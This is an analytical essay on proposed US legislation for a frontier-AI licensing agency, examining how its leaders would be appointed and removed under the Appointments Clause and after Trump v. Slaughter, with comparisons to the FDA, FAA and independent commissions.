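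In April 2025, the Center for AI Policy (2025) replaced its model bill with a narrower one, the Responsible AI Act. It exempts systems with limited uses and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. An independent auditor must first confirm that a model has adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, then reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards before it issues a deployment permit. The bill would also compensate innocent parties after an emergency intervention, much as Gladstone had wanted.

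The announcement of the new bill does not mention who would lead the office, how that person could be removed or how the office would be funded. But the audits would make it harder for the White House to get a permit for a friend's unsafe model, because a private auditor would also have to approve it. They would give less protection to a company that the President disliked, because the office could accept a good audit and keep asking for more safeguards. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors also have a reason to please them.

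### Is a new licensing agency feasible?

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two law professors, made a broader case for licences in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that lawsuits and fines come too late for people AI has already harmed, so a company should have to prove in advance that a high-risk system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and correctable. They did not specify where a licensing agency would sit, who could dismiss its head or how it would be funded. Many of the systems they had in mind are in fields such as employment and credit, so their licences would cover far more companies than a rule for frontier models.

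Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has argued for a new digital agency rather than an AI agency. *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (Brookings Institution, 2023) argues that the old regulators work too slowly, under laws that Congress wrote for an industrial economy. Wheeler wanted specialists who could write flexible rules based on risk. He, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman had earlier proposed a similar body for online platforms, and Bennet's commission bill, with its council to draft industry codes, resembles that proposal. Wheeler's case is based on speed and expertise, which a single administrator could also provide, perhaps better than a commission that must debate and vote.

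*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024), by a group of Stanford lawyers and computer scientists and their colleagues, raises doubts about such an agency. It examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally possible, and concludes that all four have an "alignment problem", a mismatch between what policymakers want from a rule and what it can achieve.

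Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version for policymakers, sets out the objections to licensing. A licensing regime would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who must apply, and standards for pre-release testing, all of which could take years to establish. At worst, licensing could make the public less safe. Researchers with little money might give up useful safety work because they could not afford a licence, and a few rich companies would gain market power.

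This is a good argument for expecting little from a new agency in its first years, but a less convincing one for never creating it, because the delay begins only when Congress acts. Guha and colleagues found similar problems with alternatives such as registration and audits, which most of the 2026 bills rely on.

The delay affects independence because a new commission with no laboratory and few scientists would have to borrow staff from the departments or rely on the companies' own tests. Whoever lent the staff would have some influence over the commission. CAIP proposed faster hiring to deal with this, but even its bill allowed for the possibility that the panels would be too short of staff to meet their deadline.

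ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed that Congress turn the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, into an independent security and regulatory agency outside the department, renamed the US AI Security Institute. The agency would keep the institute's staff and their expertise, so it would not have to start from nothing. ControlAI justified the plan on national security grounds because it considers superintelligent AI a threat to the country. In a version of the plan for any country, it gave the regulator a three-tiered licensing system and the power to prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised self-replication.

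A proposal from Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center (May 2026) would create a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence to replace a patchwork of federal and state rules. The agency would regulate the deployment of AI systems but not their development. An interdisciplinary board would review the systems with the greatest impact before release, while those in lower tiers would face audits or simple transparency rules.

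Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposes a more limited start. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) argues that governments have concentrated on which rules they want and neglected the legal machinery for making and applying them. Examples of this machinery include registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents, and "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and companies must buy oversight from one of them. The inspectors that the FRONTIER Act would license are a similar idea.

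An official who only records models in a register has few favours to grant. In a regulatory market, officials' power to grant favours would come from deciding which private regulators get and keep a licence. Political pressure would then be less direct. A President could not easily order a private regulator to fail a particular company, but could have the government threaten the regulator's licence.

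### The comparison with drug regulation

The FDA, a favourite example of people who want AI licensing, is legally an ordinary executive agency, although many of them seem to assume it is independent. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the main drug law gives its powers to the Secretary, who delegates them to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs. The President appoints the Commissioner with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the Commissioner at any time. Yet for decades Presidents and Secretaries very rarely overruled the agency in public on an individual drug.

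The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained this in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. The agency had built a reputation for scientific competence and for protecting the public among doctors, scientists, patients, members of Congress and the drug companies themselves, so a politician who overruled it could expect doctors and newspapers to take the agency's side. The best-known episode began in 1960, when FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to clear the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers.

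On this account, the FDA is independent because interfering with it would be politically damaging. A President who can lawfully dismiss the Commissioner may still decide that it is not worth the trouble. The explanation is plausible, and it should encourage anyone who thinks that Congress can no longer protect regulators from removal. But Congress cannot create a reputation by statute, and the FDA's goes back to the early twentieth century. An AI agency might face its hardest decisions in its first year, before it had built a reputation of its own.

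In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell found several reasons why approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly. A drug is a particular compound, but it is hard to define where an AI model begins and ends once other companies build on it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the worst harms. The harms may also reach people who never used the product, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but suggested that regulators first learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

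Those difficulties would also make it harder for an AI agency to earn a reputation like the FDA's. When FDA officials refuse a drug, they can point to a clinical trial, a method that doctors already trust. An AI official would often have to rely on tests whose meaning experts dispute. The harm the drug did to children elsewhere also showed the public that Kelsey had been right. But if an AI agency stopped a dangerous model before anyone used it, the developer could keep insisting that the model was harmless.

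Even the FDA's reputation did not prevent the Department of Health and Human Services from intervening in two cases, though it made the interventions controversial. In 2011, Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, who had been ready to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Two years later, a federal judge found the decision politically motivated and ordered the government to lift the restriction. In March 2025, Peter Marks, the agency's senior vaccine official, resigned after the department gave him the choice of resigning or being dismissed.

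An agency that depends on its reputation must also satisfy its audiences. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pressed the FDA to approve drugs faster, with good reason. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, so an AI agency could face pressure from a much larger public to approve new models quickly.

### What the companies have proposed

Microsoft published *Governing AI* on 25 May 2023, nine days after the first Senate hearing. The paper divided AI into applications, the models behind them, and the data centres that run the models. Existing courts and agencies would deal with the applications, while a new agency would license the most capable models and the data centres. To get a licence, a developer would have to tell the government about large training runs, assess the risks, and have internal and outside experts test the model before release.

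Microsoft argued that existing law covers most uses of AI, but that highly capable models need new rules and a regulator that understands them. It did not specify where in government the agency would sit, who could remove its head or how it would be funded. It described the obligations in much more detail, probably because it would have to meet them. Microsoft also owns many of the data centres that would need a licence, and could afford the paperwork more easily than a smaller cloud provider.

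By 2026 OpenAI was asking for less than Altman had requested three years earlier. Its *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* recommends federal institutions that can evaluate frontier systems, identify new risks and inform governance decisions. OpenAI wants these institutions to adapt as the technology changes, without "locking today's industry structure into law". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) points out that CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block its release.

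The institute, a policy research group, complained that OpenAI had specified the parts that would soon benefit companies, above all the override of state laws, in far more detail than the testing methods, thresholds and assessors. The criticism is fair, because if Congress enacted the override years before the testing institutions were set up, developers would face neither state nor federal oversight in the meantime. An administration could also press an evaluator to withhold an embarrassing result, even if the evaluator had no veto.

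Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own framework, with a testing regime modelled on that of the FAA, the aircraft regulator. The FAA is a more useful model for independence than the FDA. Both belong to departments, but Congress gave the power to certify aircraft to the FAA's Administrator instead of the Secretary of Transportation. Since 1996 the Administrator has also been able to issue most rules without the Secretary's approval. The Administrator has a five-year term, though the President can still dismiss them. S. 5616 would let the Secretary of Commerce reverse an expert's decision on an AI model. A bill that followed the FAA pattern would prevent this without creating a new commission.

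### Licensing without a statute

In March 2026, the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and leave the subject to existing regulators. Within a few months, senior officials were considering mandatory FDA-style licences, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The shift came mainly from their view of the danger, which changed after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

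In August, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the White House had already acquired a licensing power in practice, through its unpublished voluntary framework and the June export controls. Those controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Such an arrangement gives officials more discretion than CAIP's much-criticised scoring system would, because CAIP's rubrics would be public.

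*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, opposes government approval in any form. It argues that even developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate failures such as invented facts, so a government certificate would offer false security. This argument is stronger against a certificate of general safety than against a narrower test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, because testers can look for those abilities directly. A narrow test would also leave officials less room for favouritism, because they would have a much more definite question to answer.

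## How the agency's leaders would be appointed

The main bills propose three ways of filling the regulator's top posts. The two commission bills and Romney's S. 5616 give the choice to the President, with the Senate's consent. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act gives it to the Secretary of Commerce alone, and Warner's S. 5061 divides it among five officials, including the director of NIST. The Constitution restricts Congress's choice among these methods by limiting who may appoint an official with real power.

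### What the Appointments Clause requires

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, governs the choice of "Officers of the United States". The Supreme Court treats people as officers if they hold a continuing federal post and exercise significant authority under federal law. Anyone who granted or refused licences for frontier models would surely exercise such authority. The President must nominate officers and the Senate must consent, but Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers.

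Congress may not appoint officers itself. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled against the original Federal Election Commission because congressional leaders had chosen some of its members. S. 1671 would let congressional leaders pick most of its review panel, but that panel would only write a report.

An inferior officer works under the direction of someone the Senate has confirmed. In Arthrex (2021), the Supreme Court applied this test to patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The judges could cancel a patent, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their decisions. The Court held that judges appointed this way could not make final decisions, and it gave the Patent Office's director, whom the Senate confirms, the power to review their rulings. In Braidwood (2025), the Court let the Secretary of Health and Human Services appoint a panel of medical experts because the Secretary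 could dismiss them and block their recommendations.

Congress cannot both give an expert the final decision on a licence and let a Secretary appoint that expert without Senate confirmation. The FAA Administrator can make final decisions on aircraft because the Senate confirms appointments to that office. The randomly chosen "AI judges" in the Center for AI Policy's model bill would need a Senate-confirmed official above them who could review their decisions.

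If the agency's officials were improperly appointed, it could have to rehear cases they had decided. In 2018 the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for a man, before a different official, because the judge who decided his case had been improperly appointed. A developer that lost its licence would look for the same defect in the appointment of the official who decided its case.

### Heads of offices inside departments

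S. 5616 would have the President appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety with the Senate's consent. The bill sets no term of office.

The House drafts would place the appointment lower in the executive branch. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, would have the Secretary of Commerce establish CAISI within 60 days and appoint its director within another three months. The Senate would have no role in the appointment. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Secretary set up a similar centre in NIST, acting through an Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation. The current head of NIST is an under secretary whose post requires Senate confirmation, so the centre would probably have a confirmed official directly above it.

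In July, the FRONTIER Act still left the appointment to the Secretary but raised the rank of the post. The U.S. House of Representatives' text creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions. According to Representative Trahan's office (2026), this officer would hold the act's rulemaking authority, receive incident reports and license the outside inspectors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. It attributes the difference to a change of title, since the June draft gave most of these duties to CAISI's director.

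That is probably right, but changing the title does not remove the constitutional problem. After Arthrex and Braidwood, the appointment is likely to be valid only if the Secretary can overrule the Under Secretary's rules and licensing decisions. A court would probably find that the Secretary has this power as head of the department. The Secretary would then have the final say over rulemaking, although the FRONTIER Act appears to give control of it to an expert.

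Trahan's November 2026 revision would instead put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge. Assistant secretaries rank below under secretaries, and some assistant secretaries in the Commerce Department report to one. But Congress could lawfully make this official's decisions final, which it could not do for the Under Secretary in the July bill.

### What Senate consent is worth

A nominee who needs Senate confirmation has to answer senators' questions in public. A senator could ask, for example, whether the nominee would refuse a licence to a company that the President favoured. Nobody could enforce the answer, but breaking a public promise is embarrassing. A Secretary who makes the appointment alone can do so quickly and without explaining the choice.

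Confirmation is a weaker check than it used to be. Since 2013 a simple majority has been enough to end debate on nominees for executive posts, so a President whose party controls the Senate can usually win approval for almost anyone. In 2025 the Senate began to approve large groups of nominees for posts below the Cabinet with a single vote. When a Senate-confirmed official leaves a department, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the President choose an acting replacement from certain groups of officials for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. A President could therefore run S. 5616's office through acting heads for a year or more.

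The one real advantage of appointment by the Secretary is speed. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue the main regulations. In recent administrations, confirmation has often taken about six months, so a Senate-confirmed head might arrive after the deadline. Bennet and Welch's S. 1671 avoids this problem by counting its commission's first deadlines from the day the Senate has confirmed three commissioners. However, senators who disliked the law could then delay its rules by not confirming a third commissioner.

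### Warner's board

Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5061, five officials would each select at least one member of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board: the Secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury and the directors of NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary of Commerce would also appoint outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The bill does not limit how many members anyone can select, so the Secretary of Commerce could appoint enough experts to outvote all the other members. The Secretary would also decide whether a new member may see classified information, and a member denied access would lose the seat.

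After these first appointments, the board would largely choose its own members, filling vacancies either by a vote or by approving a replacement whom the chair nominates. Members would serve for up to three years and could serve one further term of the same length. They would also elect the chair, for a single term of up to two years. In both commission bills the President picks the chair, so Warner's board would be more independent in this respect.

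Warner could design it this way because the board would only identify dangerous capabilities and write best practices, so its members probably would not have enough authority to count as officers. Congress could not copy the clause for a board that granted licences, because neither the sitting members nor the director of NIST is the head of a department. Warner's later AI Safety Board would set binding standards, so its members would have to be chosen differently.

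### The commission bills side by side

The table compares S. 1671, Bennet and Welch's bill, with S. 2597, Warren and Graham's.

| | S. 1671 | S. 2597 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five, by the President with Senate consent | Five, by the President with Senate consent |
| Normal term | Five years | Five years |
| First terms | Five years for everyone | One, two, three, four and five years from enactment |
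| Party cap | Three of the five | Three of the five |
| Holdover | Until a successor takes office | The same, but only to the end of that session of Congress |
| Acting members | None | For up to 210 days |
| Chair | The President's choice | The President's choice |
| Quorum | Three | Three |

S. 1671 sets the party cap at a bare majority of the full membership, which Senator Michael Bennet's office gives as three. In both bills the cap applies only to party members, so a President could fill the other two seats with independents who fully agreed with the administration. Presidents have customarily let the other party's Senate leader suggest names for its seats on a commission, but neither bill requires this.

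Unusually, Warren and Graham's bill, S. 2597, allows acting commissioners. The Vacancies Act does not cover members of independent commissions, so a commission seat normally stays empty until the Senate confirms somebody. Under the bill, the President may appoint an acting commissioner if a seat is still vacant more than 90 days after the President first sends a nomination for it. Senators could then no longer keep seats empty by refusing to confirm nominees. But the President could fill a seat without the Senate's consent by waiting three months after the first nomination. The President could perhaps keep it filled this way by appointing one acting member after another, since the 210-day limit applies to the person and not the seat.

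The clause may not survive a legal challenge. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1898 that a subordinate can do a principal officer's work for a short time in special circumstances, but giving an outsider a full vote on whether a company keeps its licence would be much harder to defend.

### Why staggered terms matter

S. 1671 gives every commissioner a five-year term but does not stagger the first terms. It does stagger terms on its Code Council, where a third of the members change every year.

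If five commissioners took office in June 2027 under S. 1671, all their terms would end in June 2032, and the President serving from January 2029 to January 2033 could fill every seat. The new members' terms would end in June 2037, five months after the next presidential term ends, so no seat would open by expiry during that presidential term. Under S. 2597, the first terms would be staggered from one to five years, so one seat would open each June.

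| President's term | Seats that expire if all first terms last five years | Seats that expire if first terms last one to five years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 to January 2033 | Five, in June 2032 | Four, from 2029 to 2032 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | None | Four, from 2033 to 2036 |
| January 2037 to January 2041 | Five, in June 2037 | Four, from 2037 to 2040 |

Without staggered terms, each President's influence would depend on when the terms happened to expire. One President could choose a whole commission a few months before leaving office, and the next would have to keep it for four years. Early resignations would reduce this problem a little, but each replacement would serve only the rest of the old term, so the seats would still come open together. The example assumes that the President leaves members in place until their terms end, which is no longer a safe assumption after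 *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Under the party cap, the President could choose at most three members of the same party in June 2032, but that could change which party holds the majority. Suppose the President who made the first appointments gave three seats to party A and two to party B, and a President from party B takes office in January 2029. Under S. 1671, party A would keep its majority until June 2032, almost three and a half years into the new President's term.

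Under S. 2597, the new President's wait for a majority depends on who has which seat, which the first President decides when making the nominations. If the three members from party A get the longest terms, the first of their terms expires in June 2030 and the wait is about 17 months. If they get the shortest terms, one expires in June 2029 and the wait is five months. Any President would give the long terms to allies. Congress could remove this advantage by making the first members draw lots for their terms.

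Because the first terms would be counted from enactment, any delay in confirming the first commissioners would shorten their time in office. If the Senate took nine months, the member with the one-year term would serve for three months.

S. 1671 would let members stay after their terms end until the Senate confirms their successors, which would shift power toward whoever benefits from delay. Five members' terms would all end in June 2032, five months before a presidential election. A Senate controlled by the party opposing the President could refuse to confirm successors for seven months, leaving all five appointments to the next President. If the terms were staggered, the same delay would transfer only one seat.

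A President who likes the current members can also keep them on as holdovers by making no nominations, which avoids another Senate vote on them. S. 1671 requires commissioners who replaced somebody mid-term to leave by the end of the next session of Congress, but sets no limit for those who served a full term. This is probably a drafting error, since the bill borrows heavily from the Communications Act, which applies the limit to everyone.

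S. 2597 lets members stay for a much shorter time after their terms expire. A member whose term ended in June would normally have to leave around the end of the year. This limit works fairly well with staggered terms, because only one seat empties at a time. If Bennet and Welch had used the same limit without staggering, their commission could have lost all five members at once.

### The chair's control of staff and agenda

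A new President could gain influence over the commission before having a majority on it. Neither commission bill gives the chair a fixed term in that role, so the President could probably make a friendly member chair on taking office. Under both bills, the President could promote someone the Senate had confirmed only as an ordinary member, without another Senate vote. The chair of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, serves a four-year term as chair, and the Senate votes on that appointment separately.

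S. 2597 gives the chair more control over staff than S. 1671 does. The chair would select and supervise the staff, except for the other commissioners' personal staff, and would distribute the work among them. Under S. 1671, the commission would hire employees, organise them into bureaus, and have to approve the chair's choice of managing director. Each commissioner could also hire personal assistants, which matters because a member who disagrees with the chair needs someone to check the staff's analysis.

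In a licensing agency, the person who distributes the work could send a favoured company's application to a sympathetic team or delay a critic's. Neither action would appear in the voting record, because neither would require a vote. S. 1671 requires a meeting at least once a month to review the workload, where the other members might notice the delay. But neither bill's provisions on the chair let them force a decision. Congress could fix this with a simple provision allowing any two commissioners to put an application to a vote.

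### Vacancies and the quorum

A commission with fewer than three members cannot act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, fell to two members in February 2017, when its chairman resigned after President Trump gave the chair to another member. For about six months, the commission could not approve major new pipelines.

The consequences would be at least as serious for AI. If the law required a licence for each new frontier model, developers could not lawfully release one while the commission lacked a quorum. Senators who wanted a moratorium could impose one by refusing to confirm commissioners. Without a quorum, the commission also could not revoke a licence, so a model that turned out to be dangerous could stay on the market.

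Section 7 of S. 1671 would partly address the lack of a quorum by letting the commission delegate its work to a single commissioner or to employees, if a majority of the members in office agree. The energy commission did something similar for routine matters just before it lost its quorum. But courts have disagreed about whether delegated authority outlasts the quorum of the body that granted it. A company that lost before the staff would also have to ask the commissioners for review before it could go to court, and without a quorum nobody could answer the request.

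A quorum of four rather than three would make it harder for one party to act alone, because at least one member present would have to come from outside the largest party. But two members could then stop all licensing by staying away, and two vacancies would also stop it. Three seems better for a regulator whose approval companies need, perhaps with a rule that one of the three must come from outside the chair's party whenever such a member is in office.

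### Required expertise

Bennet and Welch's bill would require commissioners to be US citizens but does not require them to have expertise in technology. The commission would rely on its staff for that expertise, giving priority to applicants with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science, and would have a research office of at least 20 people. S. 2597's section on commissioners does not require expertise either.

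S. 5616 would require the Under Secretary to have "experience and expertise in national security". A retired general could meet that requirement without having evaluated an AI model. The staff's expertise would have to cover AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and eight named agencies would each lend at least one employee for a year or more.

The FRONTIER Act sets no qualifications for its Under Secretary, although expert panels would advise on licences for inspectors. The June draft included special authority to pay technical experts above the usual federal scale, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes, but the July bill dropped it.

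A qualification clause gives an agency a modest form of independence by limiting whom the President can choose. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of leadership experience. President George W. Bush signed the law but objected that it excluded many suitable candidates. In practice, the Senate has to enforce such a clause by rejecting nominees who don't meet it. The clause would therefore have little effect on a post that a Secretary fills without Senate confirmation.

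A strict technical requirement would also narrow the choice of leaders, favoring people who have worked for AI companies. This bias is easier to manage on a commission than in an office with one head. At the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, at least three of the five members must have technical qualifications in fields such as safety engineering or accident reconstruction. An AI commission with a similar rule could include someone who had built frontier models without putting that person in charge.

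## How the leaders could be removed, before and after Trump v. Slaughter

A President who can dismiss a commission's members can gain a majority without waiting for their terms to end, which may take years. Congress used to prevent this with for-cause removal clauses. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, such a clause almost certainly could not protect the leaders of an agency that licenses AI models.

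### What the bills provide on removal

An explicit for-cause clause, like the one in the FTC's statute, gives the clearest protection from dismissal. Bennet and Welch's S. 1671 has no such clause. It gives the five commissioners fixed terms but neither protects them from dismissal nor expressly allows the President to dismiss them.

The two senators took much of their wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which has no removal clause for members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). That may be why their proposal lacks one too. A clause would have seemed pointless in 1934 because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1926 that the President could dismiss executive officers at will, and it did not make an exception for commissions until 1935.

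Most of the other proposals give the final say to a single official whom the President could dismiss at will even before *Slaughter*.

| Proposal | Who would have the final say | Could the President dismiss them at will before June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1671 | Five commissioners | Uncertain, because the bill is silent |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | One Administrator | Yes |
| S. 5616 | Secretary of Commerce, on a company's appeal | Yes |
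| S. 2938 | Secretary of Energy | Yes |
| S. 5061 | Attorney General, who would do all the enforcement | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, for emergency orders | Yes |

Protecting the Under Secretaries in S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act from dismissal would have achieved little, because a Secretary whom the President could fire at will could still reverse an Under Secretary's decision or make it alone.

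### When silence could protect a commissioner

When a statute doesn't mention removal, courts ordinarily let the President dismiss the officeholder, but for commissions they sometimes assumed the opposite. The leading case is *Wiener v. United States* (1958), about a commission that compensated Americans imprisoned or interned by the enemy during the Second World War. President Eisenhower dismissed one of its members, Myron Wiener, to make room for his own choice. The statute had no removal clause, but the Supreme Court unanimously inferred that Congress had not wanted people judging individual claims to work under the threat of dismissal by the President.

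In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court similarly assumed that the President could remove members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) only for cause. Both sides had agreed on this, although the SEC's statute has no such clause. In his opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that the lack of a clause had "generally proved no bar" to the independence of the SEC or the Federal Election Commission.

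A commissioner under S. 1671 could have made a fair argument from *Wiener* that the statute implied protection from removal, because the commission would have five members from more than one party and would decide individual complaints. But it would also write rules and bring lawsuits, which the commission in *Wiener* did not, and in 2021 the Court repeated that it generally presumes an agency head serves at the President's pleasure if the statute is silent. The inference had become weak by December 2025, when the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators that the FCC was not an independent agency and pointed to the lack of a removal-protection clause in its statute.

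### From Myers to Collins

The modern law of removal began with *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before a President could remove a postmaster, but President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it. Myers sued for his pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that no President can execute the laws alone, so a President must be able to remove those who help execute them.

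The exception for commissions came nine years later. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court held unanimously that Congress could protect the FTC's members from dismissal because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive. Courts at first applied the ruling broadly to boards with several members, according to the Congressional Research Service.

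The Court then began to narrow the exception. *Free Enterprise Fund* ended an arrangement in which the President could remove SEC members only for cause, and the SEC could remove the members of an accounting board only for cause. *Seila Law* (2020) ended this protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) did the same for the single director of the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

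After *Seila Law*, Congress could not have protected the single Administrator in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill from removal, even if the centre had wanted it to. A commission still looked safe. In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice John Roberts had suggested that Congress could fix the constitutional defect in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by having several members lead it. So when Bennet, Welch, Warren and Graham wrote their bills, a commission was the only form in which Congress could still lawfully shield the heads of a powerful regulator from the President. Bennet and Welch proposed a commission but did not include a clause protecting its members from removal.

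### The decision in Slaughter

In January 2025 the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. President Trump named a new chair on his first day in office, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party. In March, Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any fault and told them only that their service no longer fitted his administration's priorities. Trump had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

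Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to let her return to work. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had ruled. Six justices then decided against her.

Writing for the majority, Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, so everyone else who exercises it acts as the President's deputy. He argued that voters can hold the President responsible for those deputies only if the President can dismiss them. His main historical support came from 1789. While creating the first executive departments, the House struck out a phrase that would have granted the President power to remove the Secretary of Foreign Affairs. It substituted wording that assumed the President already had that power.

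The contrary precedent was *Humphrey's*, a 1935 decision that treated the FTC as if it had no executive power. Later decisions, however, classified suing on the government's behalf and making binding rules for private conduct as executive. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," Roberts wrote. The majority cited the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies in its own hearings, and sue in federal court for penalties.

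Slaughter's lawyers had asked the Court to accept any limit on removal that Congress had reasonably chosen. Roberts objected that this would let Congress take over whole departments, such as the Department of Commerce. He also denied that protected agencies are free of politics, saying that agency leaders who need not fear the President usually pay more attention to Congress. That is a fair point about an agency that depends on Congress for its yearly budget, but a President can now fire a commissioner by letter, while a committee chair can only make the commissioner's job difficult.

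Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment and leaves Congress to create offices and decide how they work. Congress had protected commissioners from removal since 1887, and Presidents of both parties had signed the laws. She wrote that some decisions should not depend on "who is disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". The same concern leads people to want an independent licensing agency, and the majority did not really dispute it. Roberts answered that, under the Constitution, it is up to voters to punish a President who plays favourites.

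Sotomayor also proposed a smaller remedy, which the majority did not take up. If Congress had given the FTC too much executive power over the years, she argued, the Court could have removed the excess powers and kept the commissioners' protection from removal. Applied to AI, that approach might have allowed a protected commission to judge applications while the Justice Department brought the lawsuits.

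### Gorsuch's warning about broad powers

Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately about its consequences. Congress had given commissions wide power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed the President could not control them. Now the President can use all of those powers together. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an FCC investigation and then face a hostile FTC rule. Congress would find it difficult to take the powers back, because a President could veto the bill and an override needs two-thirds of both houses.

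Gorsuch cites the FCC's power to grant broadcasting licences according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity" as one example of an open-ended power. S. 1671 uses almost the same phrase to describe its commission's purpose. Gorsuch wants judges to cut back such powers by enforcing the rule that Congress may not give away its lawmaking power, demanding clear authority for major steps, and striking down vague laws.

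No other justice joined the opinion, and in 2025 the Court rejected a challenge of this kind to an FCC programme. A broad licensing standard would probably survive today, then, though Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that these doctrines will produce more litigation. The better reason to write a narrow standard is that a President who controls the commissioners has less room to reward a friend or punish a critic if the statute lists the tests that a model must pass.

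### What the Court left open

The majority did not define the limits of executive power. It accepted that Congress may create bodies that only investigate and inform, and it set aside the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. It also left room for functions that the executive branch has not traditionally performed. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part.

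The Court did not decide how much of the FTC's statute survives without the removal clause, because nobody had raised the question. In earlier cases it had cut out the invalid clause and kept the rest, and Roberts described that practice and gave no sign of wanting to change it. If an AI bill with a for-cause clause became law, courts would probably do the same. The President would then control an agency with the full licensing powers that Congress had meant for an independent body.

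Congress could try to prevent this by providing that the licensing powers lapse if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection from removal. Three justices wrote in 2020 that judges should follow such instructions. But then any developer could end the licensing regime by challenging that protection in court, and after *Slaughter* it would very likely win. A better fallback would be to keep the licences and reduce the commissioners' discretion.

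Companies may also use *Slaughter* to challenge what agencies have already done. Paul, Weiss expects challenges to enforcement decisions, settlements and rules. *Collins* makes such challenges harder to win, because the Court held in that case that an invalid removal clause does not by itself cancel an agency's decisions. The challenger has to show that the clause caused it harm.

### Trump v. Cook and the Federal Reserve

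On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. In August 2025, a housing official had accused her of falsely claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents from before she joined the board. Trump called on social media for her resignation and dismissed her five days later. No President had previously tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111 years. A district court ordered that Cook stay in office during her lawsuit.

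In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to suspend that order. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that courts can review whether a cause exists and that the cause must be substantial. He also held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The Court did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify her removal.

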